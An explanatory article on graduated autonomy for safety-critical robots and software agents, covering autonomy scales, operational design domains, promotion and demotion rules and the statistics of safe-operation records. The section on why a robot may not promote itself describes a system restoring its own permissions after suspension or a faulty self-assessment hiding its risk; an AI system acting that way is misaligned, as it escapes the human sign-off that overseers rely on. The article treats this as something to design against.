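# Graduated autonomy in safety-critical robots: how systems are promoted, and what humans acknowledge at each boundary

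## What is an autonomy level, and what changes at a boundary between levels?

Graduated autonomy is the practice of letting a robot act with less human help, one step at a time, as evidence of its safety builds up. Companies and regulators use it for machines that can injure people, such as self-driving cars, ships, underwater vehicles and factory robots. The *autonomy level* at each step defines which tasks the machine performs, which a human performs, and who must respond when something fails. An *autonomy boundary* is any point where that division changes. Engineers have proposed numbered scales of levels since the 1970s, but the numbers on one scale do not correspond to those on another.

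A pallet truck might drive itself from a loading dock to the storage racks, across an aisle where people walk. In *supervised operation*, an operator follows the truck, watches it continuously and carries a stop button. If the truck's scanner misses a worker stepping out from behind a rack, the operator has to notice and press the button. This override is called an *intervention*. If she misses the worker too, an investigation will start with her and the employer who assigned her to watch.

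In *conditional autonomy* she does other work nearby, and nobody watches the aisle. The truck monitors its own scanner, brakes and route. When it meets something it cannot handle, such as a collapsed pallet across its path, it sends her a request, and she must take over within a set time. Before the request she has no duty to watch, so blame for a collision would likely fall on the manufacturer or the firm that put the truck to work. Once she has received the request and had a fair amount of time to react, the blame may fall on her.

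In *full autonomy*, no human stands by. Within stated conditions, the truck drives itself and handles its own failures, for instance by braking and waiting in a marked bay. A technician may collect it an hour later, but nobody's safety depends on how quickly she arrives. The firm that runs the truck and the company that built it are responsible for any harm.

Legal liability depends on national law and the facts of the accident, and a human supervisor does not excuse the maker of a faulty scanner. As Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) argue in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, only people bear responsibility for consequences, and only people decide how much authority a machine gets.

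### The main scales

The most influential scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. Sheridan and Verplank were interested in supervisory control, in which a computer runs the machine for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally intervenes. Their ten levels grade how a human and a computer divide a single decision. At level 1 the human does everything. Over the next few levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it acts on its choice only if the human approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the human objects in time. From level 7 to level 9 the computer acts first, and the levels differ only in how much it reports afterwards. At level 10 the human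 has no part in the decision.

Three of the scale's ten levels concern reporting after the event, which matters little to a worker in the path of a pallet truck. None of the ten specifies who must act when the computer's choice turns out to be wrong.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the single number with four, rating how automated a system is at acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. A pallet truck might detect obstacles and work out a detour on its own, but wait for a person to approve the detour. They made this division because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", so a designer has to consider what each choice leaves for the person to do. Researchers still use this scheme. *Human–Robot Interaction in Agriculture*, a systematic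 review, applies a ten-point scale to the decision and action stages of farm robots. At level 4 the robot proposes an action and the farmer can choose something else, while at level 6 the farmer has a limited time to veto the action before the robot proceeds.

The common reference for road vehicles is J3016, a standard first issued in 2014 by the engineering body SAE International. Its six levels, numbered 0 to 5, depend on who drives, who watches the road and who deals with a failure. Level 2 is supervised operation, in which a feature steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Level 3 is conditional autonomy, in which the feature does all the driving but a person must be ready to take over on request. A level 4 feature also deals with its own failures, within stated conditions. Level 5 removes those conditions, so the car can go wherever a competent human could drive it. J3016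 uses the word "full" only for level 5, but a level 4 taxi that serves one city already has full autonomy in the same sense as the pallet truck.

*Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) sets out a ten-level scale for robots in general, from teleoperation to full autonomy, based on who senses, who plans and who acts. The ninth level is supervisory control, where the robot performs the whole task while a human continuously monitors it and can override it. The same division of work on a road would be level 2 on J3016, whose highest level is 5. The rankings differ because Beer and colleagues emphasize how much the robot does, while J3016 emphasizes what the human must still do if the robot fails. The human's remaining duty is more useful to know when making a safety decision, and a developer who quotes a high number from a scale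 of robot ability has not provided that information.

| Scale | What it grades | What the level attaches to |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | Who selects, approves and starts an action, and what the computer reports | One decision |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | How far automation goes in each of four functions | Each function separately |
| SAE J3016 | Who drives, who watches and who handles a failure | A driving feature while it is on |
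| Beer and colleagues | Who senses, plans and acts | A robot doing a task |

### Operational design domain and fallback

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, including place, weather, speed, traffic and the state of the equipment. The pallet truck's ODD might be a dry indoor floor, a speed below 6 km/h, loads under a tonne and a clean scanner.

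A level without an ODD carries very little information. Bradshaw and colleagues give the example of a household thermostat, which runs the heating unsupervised but would be useless outdoors in an Antarctic winter. Almost any machine can be fully autonomous if its operating conditions are narrow enough. One pallet truck may run without a human standby behind a locked gate at night, and another may do so in the daytime among people picking orders. Both have the same level, but the daytime truck needs much stronger evidence. An operator can extend a machine's freedom by raising the level or by widening the ODD. If a truck drives itself only on dry floors and a person drives it on wet ones, allowing it to drive itself on wet floors widens the ODD without changing the level. This still moves an autonomy boundary, and it deserves the same scrutiny as raising the level would.

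The *fallback* is what the system does when it cannot continue normally. A pallet truck at walking pace can safely stop, but a car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new danger. A ship holding its position against a current needs power and steering, which may be what failed. If a machine has no safe fallback of its own, a human has to provide one, and the system can reach conditional autonomy at most, however well it performs in normal conditions.

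Any automatic fallback also depends on detection. If dust slowly clouds the truck's scanner and the software does not detect it, the truck sends no request and does not stop. A supervisor walking behind might see the truck drifting towards the racks, but an operator at a desk will not, because conditional autonomy does not require her to watch. Moving from supervised operation to conditional autonomy therefore shifts the task of noticing problems from the human to the machine, and a record of smooth driving under supervision is only indirect evidence that the machine can do this.

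### A whole vehicle or a single function

Using one label for a large machine can cause problems, as shipping shows. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, sorted ships into four degrees of autonomy for its 2018 to 2021 review of how its rules would apply to autonomous ships. Degree one ships had a crew and some automated processes. Degree two ships were controlled remotely with seafarers still on board, and degree three ships were controlled remotely with nobody on board. Degree four ships had an operating system that made its own decisions.

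A ship, however, has to navigate, run its engines, watch for fire, look after its cargo and moor. On many ordinary merchant ships, the engine room runs unattended at night while an officer keeps watch on the bridge, and no single degree of autonomy describes both arrangements. In its review, the IMO accepted that a ship might operate at several degrees during one voyage. Its 2026 code for autonomous ships instead uses modes that are set separately for each function.

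Similarly, on land, J3016 assigns a level to a feature, so one car may be at level 3 in a motorway traffic jam, at level 2 once the traffic speeds up and at level 0 when the driver switches everything off. In medicine, *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends reporting four things about a clinical robot: what it can sense, plan or carry out; what its software can recommend; how far the work proceeds without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable. A single label can hide large differences among these four.

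Rating each function separately makes the current state harder to track. Four functions with three possible levels each give 81 combinations, and the person on duty has to know which one applies at the moment. Functions also depend on one another. If a ship steers itself while a human controls the engines, both the human and the steering system have to respond to a loss of power. Someone therefore has to examine the combinations a ship will actually use, as well as each function by itself.

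### Promotion, activation and handover

People use phrases like "switching to autonomous" for three different events. These events differ in how long the decision takes and who can properly make it.

*Promotion* is a lasting increase in the level a system may use, and *demotion* is a lasting decrease. The warehouse promotes its trucks when it decides that they no longer need someone walking behind them. Such a decision rests on months of evidence and needs a *sign-off*, a recorded decision by a named person or body that the promotion is justified. A demotion may have to happen within hours of an accident, but it should also be recorded.

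Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage by itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A promotion increases self-directedness, but the evidence for it has to concern self-sufficiency. They call it over-trust when a machine has more freedom than its ability supports, and under-reliance when it has less. Their example of under-reliance is NASA's early Mars rovers, which a large team of engineers micromanaged because the consequences of failure were so serious. That caution is easy to defend, since nobody could have gone to Mars to right an overturned rover, and it shows that ability alone does not determine the appropriate autonomy level.

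*Activation* means switching on a mode that the system already has permission to use. The operator does this at the start of a task, after checking that conditions fall inside the ODD, and needs no new sign-off. If the mode requires a human to watch or stand by, that person should give an *acknowledgment*, an action that confirms she has accepted the duty. A fully autonomous truck can start on a timer without any acknowledgment.

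*Handover* is a transfer of control between machine and human during operation, within the permitted autonomy level, and it takes seconds. When control passes to a human, the system needs an acknowledgment, because otherwise each side may assume that the other is in charge. If nobody answers a takeover request, the system has to go to a fallback. In the late 1970s, an experimental manipulator at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had a separate "takeover" state because the operator's control arm and the working arm were usually in different positions when the human took hold. That mismatch had to be resolved before manual work could resume.

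| Event | What changes | Time for the decision | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promotion | The level the system may use | Months | Sign-off |
| Activation | The mode in use, within the permission | Minutes, at the start of a task | Acknowledgment from any human with a duty in that mode |
| Handover | Who has control now | Seconds | Acknowledgment when a human takes control |

Confusion does the most harm when a promotion looks like an activation. Suppose the truck's maker sends out a software update with a new "unattended" button, and a shift worker presses it. If nobody with authority has signed off on the new mode, the worker has promoted the truck herself, without evidence and probably without knowing it. Her button press confirms that she started the mode but is no evidence that the mode is safe.

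### Are the levels a ladder?

Bradshaw and colleagues reject the idea, suggested by the word "promotion", that every higher autonomy level is an improvement. They draw on a 2012 report by a task force of the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The task force found that developers had misread Sheridan's levels as steps of increasing difficulty, and it recommended that the Department of Defense stop debating definitions of levels. In practice, a mission consists of many functions, some of them simultaneous, and the division of each between human and computer can change from moment to moment. Bradshaw and colleagues add that the order of the levels is unclear, because it is often impossible to tell which of two actions is "higher", and a machine can have a great deal of freedom but very little ability. They also argue that the idea of a handover stops making sense when people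 and machines cooperate closely and continuously on a task.

Bradshaw and colleagues also deny that more autonomy is always better. Automation creates new work for people, such as monitoring and coordination, often at the wrong moment. Organisations also tend to use up whatever effort they save, which the paper calls the law of stretched systems. A warehouse that no longer needs one operator per truck is likely to give one operator six trucks, and the safety of the promotion then depends on an untested arrangement.

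All this comes from an essay that reasons from cases and an expert panel, with no experiment of its own. Other research supports parts of it. Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, reviewed 500 papers. Of these, 238 used the word autonomy only as a label. Another 235 defined it or implied a definition, and 178 of those meant operation without a human operator. Kim and colleagues argue that human involvement and robot involvement can vary independently. A remotely driven robot and a drone swarm both keep a human operator busy, so a scale that measures only human involvement rates them the same, even though the swarm does far more by itself. A level also specifies what a person is supposed to do without ensuring that she will do it well. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with the human-factors researcher David Kaber, agree with him that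 models of levels may fail to describe how operators behave in complex systems.

The practical argument for levels is that some decisions about autonomy are yes or no. A regulator has to decide whether a vehicle may run with nobody at the wheel. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars with and without a safety driver. Likewise, the warehouse operator needs to know whether she must watch the truck tonight, and she can't get that answer from a profile along several dimensions.

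The task force objected to using levels as a plan for developing technology, but levels can still serve as permissions. Permissions can be discrete without forming a ranked sequence. The 2021 edition of J3016 states that a higher level does not imply a better, more sophisticated or later-deployed system. A developer can go from supervised operation straight to full autonomy without ever asking a human to stand by. A warehouse can keep its trucks under supervision permanently because the aisle is too crowded for anything else. The critics' arguments do rule out defining a permission by a number alone. It also has to name the function, the ODD and the fallback.

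## What would a rule for promoting a robot look like?

A rule for promoting and demoting a robot can be a state machine, which lists the states the robot can be in and the conditions for moving between them. Each state defines what the robot is permitted to do. A rule for moving from supervised operation to conditional autonomy could have five states.

| State | What the robot may do | What ends the state |
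|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Work while a person watches | The record meets the evidence threshold |
| Eligible | The same as before | A named person signs off or refuses |
| Probation | Work unwatched under extra limits, such as a lower speed | A clean trial period, or a fault |
| Conditional autonomy | Work unwatched throughout its ODD | An incident, a worsening record, or a change to the robot or the site |
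| Suspended | Stop, or work under supervision | A correction, new evidence and a new sign-off |

The "eligible" state separates the evidence from the decision to promote, because a robot that meets the threshold gets no more autonomy until someone with authority signs the promotion. Probation tests how the robot performs when no one is watching it, which supervised work cannot do.

Three proposals from 2026 supply parts of a rule for promoting a robot. One covers single robots at single sites, another covers safety claims about AI-driven robots in general, and the third covers software agents. None reports a field trial.

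### Levels of Earned Autonomy

In August 2026 Wybe Labs, based in Norway and the United States, published a draft of LEA-1 (Levels of Earned Autonomy), which is open for comment until 30 November. In *ARC*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Eide and Holt (2026) present LEA-1 as the last of three checks. The ASIMOV benchmark tests the AI model, an independent body assesses the whole robot under a scheme called CRAB, and LEA-1 is then used to decide whether the robot may do a particular job in a particular place. Their central argument is that being able to do a task does not amount to permission to do it. Both authors work for Wybe Labs, and they disclose in *CRAB-H* (2026) that the company develops governance tools commercially. It would presumably benefit if hospitals adopted LEA-1.

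A permission under LEA-1 is a *grant*, which binds one identified robot, one class of task and one site. The same robot can hold a grant for moving stock in a warehouse and a lower one for carrying meals in a care home. Grants have levels from A0 to A5:

- A0: teleoperation
- A1: assisted execution
- A2: supervised task autonomy
- A3: conditional autonomy
- A4: limited high autonomy
- A5: open autonomy, with no supervision and no limits on conditions

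A new grant is provisional, and it becomes earned once the robot's record meets a threshold. Eide and Holt give an illustrative threshold for A3 in a care institution, for a robot that works near people without physically helping them:

- at least 400 supervised hours on the task at the site
- at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, counting only those that the robot's behaviour caused
- fallback integrity of at least 98%
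- no unresolved incident at the level of a near miss, a minor injury or anything worse

Fallback integrity measures how reliably the robot follows a set sequence when something goes wrong. The robot has to secure whatever it is holding, announce its status, withdraw to a safe position, notify the responsible person and wait. If a blockage happens to clear before the robot has followed the sequence, the event counts against it.

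Under these numbers, a robot with 400 hours can have had only one intervention, and a robot with two needs at least 800 hours. A single failed fallback takes a robot below 98% if it has met fewer than 50 problems. But a robot that has met only three problems and handled them all scores 100%, so the 98% threshold would be more informative if it also required a minimum number of problems.

Eide and Holt call the values informed proposals and say nobody has validated them empirically. They hope to calibrate them with data from ROBOWELL, a Nordic research programme on robots in residential care that runs until 2029, but the company has only announced that it will approach the programme. How much 400 hours can prove statistically is a separate problem. For comparison, *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety scheme for automated laboratories, requires an incident-free history of typically "hundreds of successful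 operations" before a system needs less human oversight. A delivery robot that made three deliveries an hour would complete 1,200 in 400 hours.

LEA-1 also sets limits that stay in place no matter how long a robot operates without problems. A robot that physically assists people cannot rise above A2, and someone must supervise it live. For clinical actions the limit is A1, and the robot can be at most an instrument used by healthcare staff. Eide and Holt argue that physical help requires an understanding of the situation that autonomous systems cannot reliably provide. They cite a 2022 study by Saplacan and Tørresen, but it examines how older people perceive social robots, so it is weak support for a limit meant to prevent injuries.

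Eide and Holt's own wheelchair example in *CRAB-H* makes a better case. When a robot moves a patient from bed to wheelchair, assessors may disagree about whether it preserved the patient's dignity. If their scores do not agree closely enough, Eide and Holt take dignity out of the certification and require a person to supervise that aspect of every transfer, because a threshold is useless when assessors cannot agree on how to score the evidence.

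Another set of caps depends on how the robot learns, because a robot that keeps learning after its supervised hours may no longer behave as it did when it earned the grant. A robot whose software is frozen, or changes only through tested releases, can reach A4. One that learns on site can reach A3. One that learns from a whole fleet can reach only A2, unless each site controls which updates it receives.

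LEA-1 has no route to A5, because Eide and Holt believe the available evidence cannot support it. This refusal is sensible because open autonomy has no ODD, so an applicant would need evidence about every condition the robot might meet.

### Graded trustworthiness levels

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey by the company Xspark AI and several universities, grades how well evidence supports a safety claim about an AI system with a physical body. The levels run from T0, where there is only a demonstration or prototype, to T5. Each level applies to one combination of system, task, environment, authority and evidence, so a robot with a very capable AI model can be at T1, while a simple industrial machine in a tightly controlled cell can be at T4.

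| Transition | What the developer has to establish |
|---|---|
| T0 to T1 | Reproducible behaviour within independent limits on speed, force and workspace, under continuous supervision |
| T1 to T2 | Autonomous performance of selected skills, with monitoring, explicit limits on authority and set responses to known faults |
| T2 to T3 | Performance of a complete task within validated conditions, including detecting when to stop or ask for help |
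| T3 to T4 | Handling of a defined set of foreseeable failures without prompt human help |
| T4 to T5 | A process that keeps the safety claim valid as tasks, software and conditions change |

The step from T2 to T3 resembles a promotion to conditional autonomy, and the step from T3 to T4 resembles a promotion to full autonomy. The match is loose because Yang and colleagues use the levels to grade the support for a claim, not autonomy.

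They assess five areas: capability, safety, the reliability of the hardware and its fallbacks, the evidence, and governance during use. The overall level cannot exceed the level of the weakest safety-critical area. Eide and Holt apply a similar principle to an imaginary meal-delivery robot in a care home. Its weighted average is 857 out of 1,000, but it scores only 720 for coping with unfamiliar situations, below the illustrative minimum of 750. It therefore stays under supervision despite its high average.

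Yang and colleagues leave numerical thresholds to standards for each field. They describe the hierarchy as an analytical tool, and nobody could use it to promote a particular robot until someone supplies those numbers. It is more useful as a list of what a promotion should cover. Someone applying for T3, for example, would have to show that the robot recognises when it should stop, which a count of completed deliveries does not establish.

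LEA-1 restricts robots that learn in use, while Yang and colleagues reserve their highest level, T5, for systems whose operators can manage change. These positions are compatible, because LEA-1 is strictest about changes that nobody reviews at the site, and T5 requires traceable updates and repeated review.

### The Digital Apprentice rule

Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, propose a rule for software agents that do professional work such as drafting advice. The agent earns autonomy separately for each skill. Let ρ be the share of outputs in a batch that a human reviewer had to correct. The agent moves up a level only if

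ρ(now) < ρ(three batches ago), and ρ(now) ≤ a set limit, and S, and H = 1.

S means enough outputs pass an automatic quality check, and it applies only where a validated check exists. H = 1 means a human has recorded an authorization. The system automatically demotes the agent if ρ rises above a second limit or if the agent's inputs become too unfamiliar.

Under the first condition, an agent with no corrections in either batch cannot move up, because it has not improved. For a delivery robot that rarely needs intervention, a low and stable intervention rate would be a better test than a falling one. Weber and Taneja's only experiment used 40 to 60 text prompts per experimental condition, with a language model as judge. It illustrated how they measure and restore quality, but did not test whether promoted agents performed safely.

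### A hospital delivery robot

Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry meals from a ward kitchen to patients' doors. It would work near people without physically helping them, and its software would change only through tested releases, so LEA-1 would allow A3. The hospital starts it at A2. A porter walks with the robot for ten hours a day and can stop it at any time.

After forty days the robot has its 400 hours, but the porter has intervened twice, once when it tried to squeeze past a drip stand and once when it entered the wrong room. That is 0.5 interventions per 100 hours, twice the limit. The hospital continues to 800 hours without another intervention, which brings the rate down to 0.25. By then the robot has met 60 problems, such as beds blocking the corridor, and followed its fallback sequence in 59 of them. In the remaining case a nurse moved the bed before the robot had notified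 anyone. Its fallback integrity is 98.3%, which meets the threshold.

The hospital should fix the start date of its assessment window in advance. Eide and Holt ask for a continuous window but don't specify when it begins, and an operator who can choose the start afterwards can wait for a lucky stretch. The hospital could, for example, discard the early weeks and count 400 hours from just after the first intervention.

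The robot is now eligible, but the porter still walks with it. The site operator and a named responsible person review the record and sign a grant for A3. The grant covers meal delivery on this ward, states the ODD and identifies who must respond when the robot signals for help.

In Eide and Holt's care-home case, the provisional period is entirely at A2 and the target is an earned grant at A3, so the robot would finish its probation before it ever worked unwatched. The hospital adds its own probation for the first 200 unwatched hours, when the robot runs at half speed, in the daytime, with a porter on the ward.

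Three weeks after the probation ends, the robot turns a corner, brakes hard and stops just short of a patient with a walking frame. Nobody falls. LEA-1 has three classes of incident:

| Class | What happened | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | A procedural deviation without injury | An entry in the log, which counts against fallback integrity |
| S2 | A near miss or minor injury | Suspension of the grant |
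| S3 | An injury that needs treatment, or any harm to a vulnerable person | Revocation of the grant and a mandatory report |

This was a near miss, so the robot loses its A3 permission and drops to A2. If it had bruised the patient, who would probably count as a vulnerable person, the hospital would have lost the grant altogether. The robot backs away, notifies the porter and waits. It makes no further deliveries until she arrives and confirms that she is supervising it.

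The investigation finds that a linen trolley parked at the corner hid the patient from the robot's scanner, and that the robot took blind corners too fast. The manufacturer releases an update that slows the robot at blind corners. *ARC* contains no detailed procedure for restoring a suspended grant, but the other proposals suggest what the hospital should have to show.

The hospital first has to show that it has dealt with the cause of the failure. Yang and colleagues want operators to look for organisational causes as well as technical ones, and to check that the fix works before the robot returns to service. The hospital therefore has to find somewhere else for the trolley as well as install the update. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a sequel about robots already in service, adds that every confirmed failure must become a compulsory scenario in the next certification. For that test, the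 hospital puts the trolley back, hides a dummy behind it and repeatedly sends the robot round the corner.

Twenty runs without a failure would show that the update works, but not that it works reliably. Eide and Holt note in *CRAB-H* that this result is still compatible with a failure rate of about 14%, at 95% confidence. The robot also needs a new period of supervised work, and proposals differ on how much. Weber and Taneja would require an agent to satisfy the whole promotion rule again and obtain a new authorization. Yang and colleagues accept targeted tests after a minor change and a renewed evaluation after a major one.

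Requiring another 400 hours would be the cautious choice, because the update changed the behaviour that caused the incident. It would also occupy a porter for forty days. A ward manager who expects that penalty has a reason to record the next near miss as a procedural deviation, which would not trigger a suspension. Demotion is automatic only after someone has classified the incident, so whoever classifies it should not also be responsible for finding the porter.

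### Should demotion be automatic?

Eide and Holt, like Weber and Taneja, require a person to approve a robot's promotion but let the system demote it without approval. The main reason is that a mistaken promotion can injure a patient, while a needless demotion wastes a porter's time. Automatic demotion also prevents a manager who is short of staff from putting off the decision for a week.

Sensors and logs can be wrong, which is a problem for a rule that relies on them. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt point out that if a robot's permission depended on its worst reading ever, one faulty sensor could permanently lower that permission, and any robot that stayed in service long enough would end up with none at all. They propose quarantining a single bad reading until a second reading or a check of its source confirms it. After recertification, the robot gets a new baseline, and the original logs stay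 intact for auditors.

Under quarantine, a robot with a real fault keeps working until the fault recurs. That is tolerable if the robot has become slower at planning routes, but not if it has stopped recognising people. Eide and Holt therefore exempt the most dangerous signs from quarantine. A collision, excessive force or a sudden exit from the ODD triggers an immediate transition to a safe condition. An extreme failure in a single ability, such as recognising people, immediately narrows what the robot may do. For vaguer warnings, which will often be false alarms, they recommend responses that cause little disruption. Weber and Taneja deal with the same problem by demoting an agent based on how often it is corrected, so that one poor output does not move it up and down between levels.

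Demoting a robot to supervised operation also requires a supervisor. If the hospital has given the porter other work since the promotion, an automatic change from A3 to A2 leaves nobody watching a robot that is officially supervised. The system should go to its fallback first and resume only when someone has acknowledged the duty to watch. That fallback need not be an immediate stop, which Yang and colleagues note can be dangerous when a robot is supporting a person or carrying a load. In *ARC-2*, withdrawing permission and physically stopping the robot are separate steps.

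The proposals disagree about what to do when a robot's surroundings change but the robot does not. Suppose the ward gradually fills with patients who are less steady on their feet. Eide and Holt would recertify the robot or redraw its ODD but would not demote it, because it has not become worse. Yang and colleagues list a change in the operating domain among the grounds for a downgrade. The second approach is safer. Even though the robot has not changed, the evidence for it no longer covers the conditions it works in. Recertification may take months, and the robot can work under supervision in the meantime.

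### Should evidence transfer between sites?

LEA-1 divides workplaces into controlled industrial sites, certified institutions and private homes. Evidence from a more controlled class does not count in a less controlled one, so warehouse work would not help a robot qualify for a hospital ward. The 400 hours must also come from the site itself. Eide and Holt cite a report by the manufacturer Diligent Robotics that its Moxi robot has made more than 1.25 million autonomous hospital deliveries. Under their rule, none of those deliveries would count towards the 400 hours at a new hospital.

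The case for this strictness is that a robot's failure rate depends on the situations it encounters. Warehouse staff are trained and know where the robots run. A hospital patient may be confused, half asleep or attached to a drip, and a robot that has only worked in warehouses has no record of operating around such people.

However, some evidence does not depend on the site. A robot's braking distance on the same type of floor, or its ability to detect a failing battery, should be much the same in both hospitals. If each site uses only its own evidence, it will also have too few operating hours to reveal rare faults. It would make more sense for the new hospital to accept earlier hardware tests and collect new evidence on how the robot copes with its corridors and patients.

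The scheme already does some of this, because the CRAB assessment travels with the robot. But Eide and Holt justify it by claiming that capability stays the same from site to site and only permission varies. That claim is too strong, because a robot that detects people well in a bright warehouse may detect them poorly on a hospital ward at night. In *ARC-2*, they themselves accept that a change in surroundings can invalidate a robot's certified baseline.

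Evidence of a problem should carry over between sites more readily than evidence of safe operation. The near miss at the corner matters to every hospital whose robots run the same software, even if none of the first hospital's incident-free hours count there. A scheme that ties each grant of autonomy to one robot and one site needs a way to share such findings with other sites.

### Why a robot may not promote itself

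Weber and Taneja state that an agent cannot promote itself, and under LEA-1 the site operator and a named person are responsible for the authorization. Barring self-promotion guards against faults that affect both a robot's behaviour and its self-assessment. A scanner that fails to detect patients will also fail to record near misses with them, so the robot's own record may improve as the robot becomes more dangerous.

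A human signature solves this only if the signer has information from another source. The intervention count is partly independent, because a porter decides when to intervene, but it depends on whether she is paying attention. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean the reviewer has stopped checking, and recommend planting occasional errors to find out. The hospital could occasionally send the robot toward the wrong room and record whether the porter stops it.

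The ban also has to cover robots that promote themselves indirectly, for example by running a self-test after a suspension and then restoring their own permission. Yang and colleagues therefore require renewed authority before work resumes and a limit on repeated automatic recovery attempts. They also oppose installing an update just because it improves average benchmark performance, since it may weaken a safety limit that the earlier evidence relied on.

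The practical objection is the workload. A hospital group with 200 robots, each doing three kinds of task, would need 600 grants under LEA-1, and every suspension would add another decision. A manager who signs them all in one afternoon has probably not read the records. The group could reduce the load by reviewing identical robots on the same ward together, but *ARC* leaves unclear whether the group may pool the robots' hours. If it may, ten robots could reach the threshold after only 40 hours each.

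## How much safe operation justifies the next level?

A record of safe operation is only a sample of how a robot behaves. Luck can make a robot look better or worse than it is for a month, so whoever signs a promotion needs to know how easily luck could have produced the record. When failures are rare, it usually could have done so easily, as with LEA-1's 400 hours.

### What a clean record rules out

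Suppose a robot fails at a constant average rate of r per hour, and that one failure makes the next neither more nor less likely. The chance that it works for n hours without failing is e^(−rn). To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3, and r ≈ 3/n.

After n runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. A robot with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of producing that record. The same formula works for miles or deliveries. Twenty clean runs round a blind corner prove little, because the upper limit is still 3/20, or 15% (14% by the exact calculation).

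If the record contains failures, a larger number replaces the 3: about 4.7 for one failure and 6.3 for two. LEA-1's illustrative threshold is 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, and all four of these records meet it:

| Record | Observed rate per 100 hours | 95% upper limit per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 400 hours, no interventions | 0 | 0.75 |
| 400 hours, one intervention | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| 800 hours, two interventions | 0.25 | 0.79 |
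| 1,200 hours, no interventions | 0 | 0.25 |

Only the last record shows that the robot's true rate is within the threshold. The third is from the hospital robot in the previous section, which could need interventions three times as often as its record suggests. A robot with a true rate of 0.75 interventions per 100 hours, three times the threshold, has about a 20% chance of needing no more than one in its first 400 hours.

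If the hospital required 1,200 hours without an intervention, though, it would hold back most of the robots that deserved promotion. A robot that needs only 0.1 interventions per 100 hours is well within the limit, but it has just a 30% chance of meeting that requirement.

Interventions are also much more common than injuries, which are the hospital's main concern. To show that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 hours, the hospital would need 300,000 hours without an injury, which is more than a single site can collect by itself. One robot working ten hours a day would take 82 years, and a hundred robots would take ten months.

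### Crash-free miles

Suppose a driverless car completes 50,000 miles without a crash, a distance found in California's permit rules. The upper limit on its crash rate is 3/50,000, or one crash per 16,700 miles. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on research at the RAND Corporation, gives rates for human drivers for comparison. The last column applies the 3/n formula to those rates.

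| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Average distance between events | Event-free miles needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any crash, including an estimate of unreported ones | 382 | 262,000 miles | 0.8 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 526,000 miles | 1.6 million |
| Reported injury | 77 | 1.3 million miles | 3.9 million |
| Death | 1.09 | 92 million miles | 275 million |

After driving 50,000 miles without a crash, the car could still have a crash rate sixteen times that of a human driver. The test can identify very unsafe cars, since one that averaged a crash every 5,000 miles would almost certainly fail, but it provides almost no information about the risk of injury or death.

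The figure of 275 million miles comes from *Driving to safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), the classic statement of this problem. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, as Strigini (2021) notes, and a single death would invalidate the calculation. *Driving to safety* estimates that showing a car is 20% safer than a human driver would take about 5 billion miles, or some 225 years of driving by the same fleet, because the two death rates are so close that telling them apart requires data on many deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety with respect to injuries and deaths.

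### What a clean record predicts

Software engineers had met the same difficulty decades earlier. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. They asked how long a system is likely to keep working after t₀ hours without a failure. If the observer has no other information, the chance that it works for another t hours is

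t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A hospital delivery robot with 400 clean hours therefore has an even chance of completing the next 400 without failure, but a 95% chance of completing only the next 21. By the same formula, an even chance of a billion clean hours requires a billion clean hours of testing, or about 114,000 years for one machine.

Littlewood and Strigini also examined whether finding and fixing faults offers a quicker route. In test data from one command and control system, the average time between failures kept rising as engineers removed faults, but each improvement took longer. After the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Testing tends to reveal the most frequent faults first and leave the rare ones, so a steep early improvement is a poor basis for predicting how safe a robot will eventually become.

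Both results assume that the trial resembles later use, so 400 hours in quiet corridors show little about visiting time.

### Using what engineers already know

Before a robot begins supervised work, its developers have run simulations, tested the brakes and checked the safety monitor, a separate and usually simpler system that can stop the robot. An assessor can combine this knowledge with the operating record using *Bayesian inference*. She starts with a *prior*, her estimate of how probable different failure rates are, and updates it as evidence comes in.

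The usual method requires a probability for every possible failure rate, but nobody can justify probabilities that detailed. Analysts often choose a mathematically convenient probability curve instead, and with so few failures to learn from, that choice can largely determine the answer.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires much less. In the version in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020), the assessor states the lowest failure rate she considers credible and how confident she is that the system meets an engineering goal, which is stricter than the safety limit she wants to demonstrate. Many priors fit those statements, and the calculation uses the one that gives the least confidence in safety. If the record has no failures, the system in this worst case either only just meets the goal or has a failure rate barely above the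 safety limit, where it is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable system in a trial.

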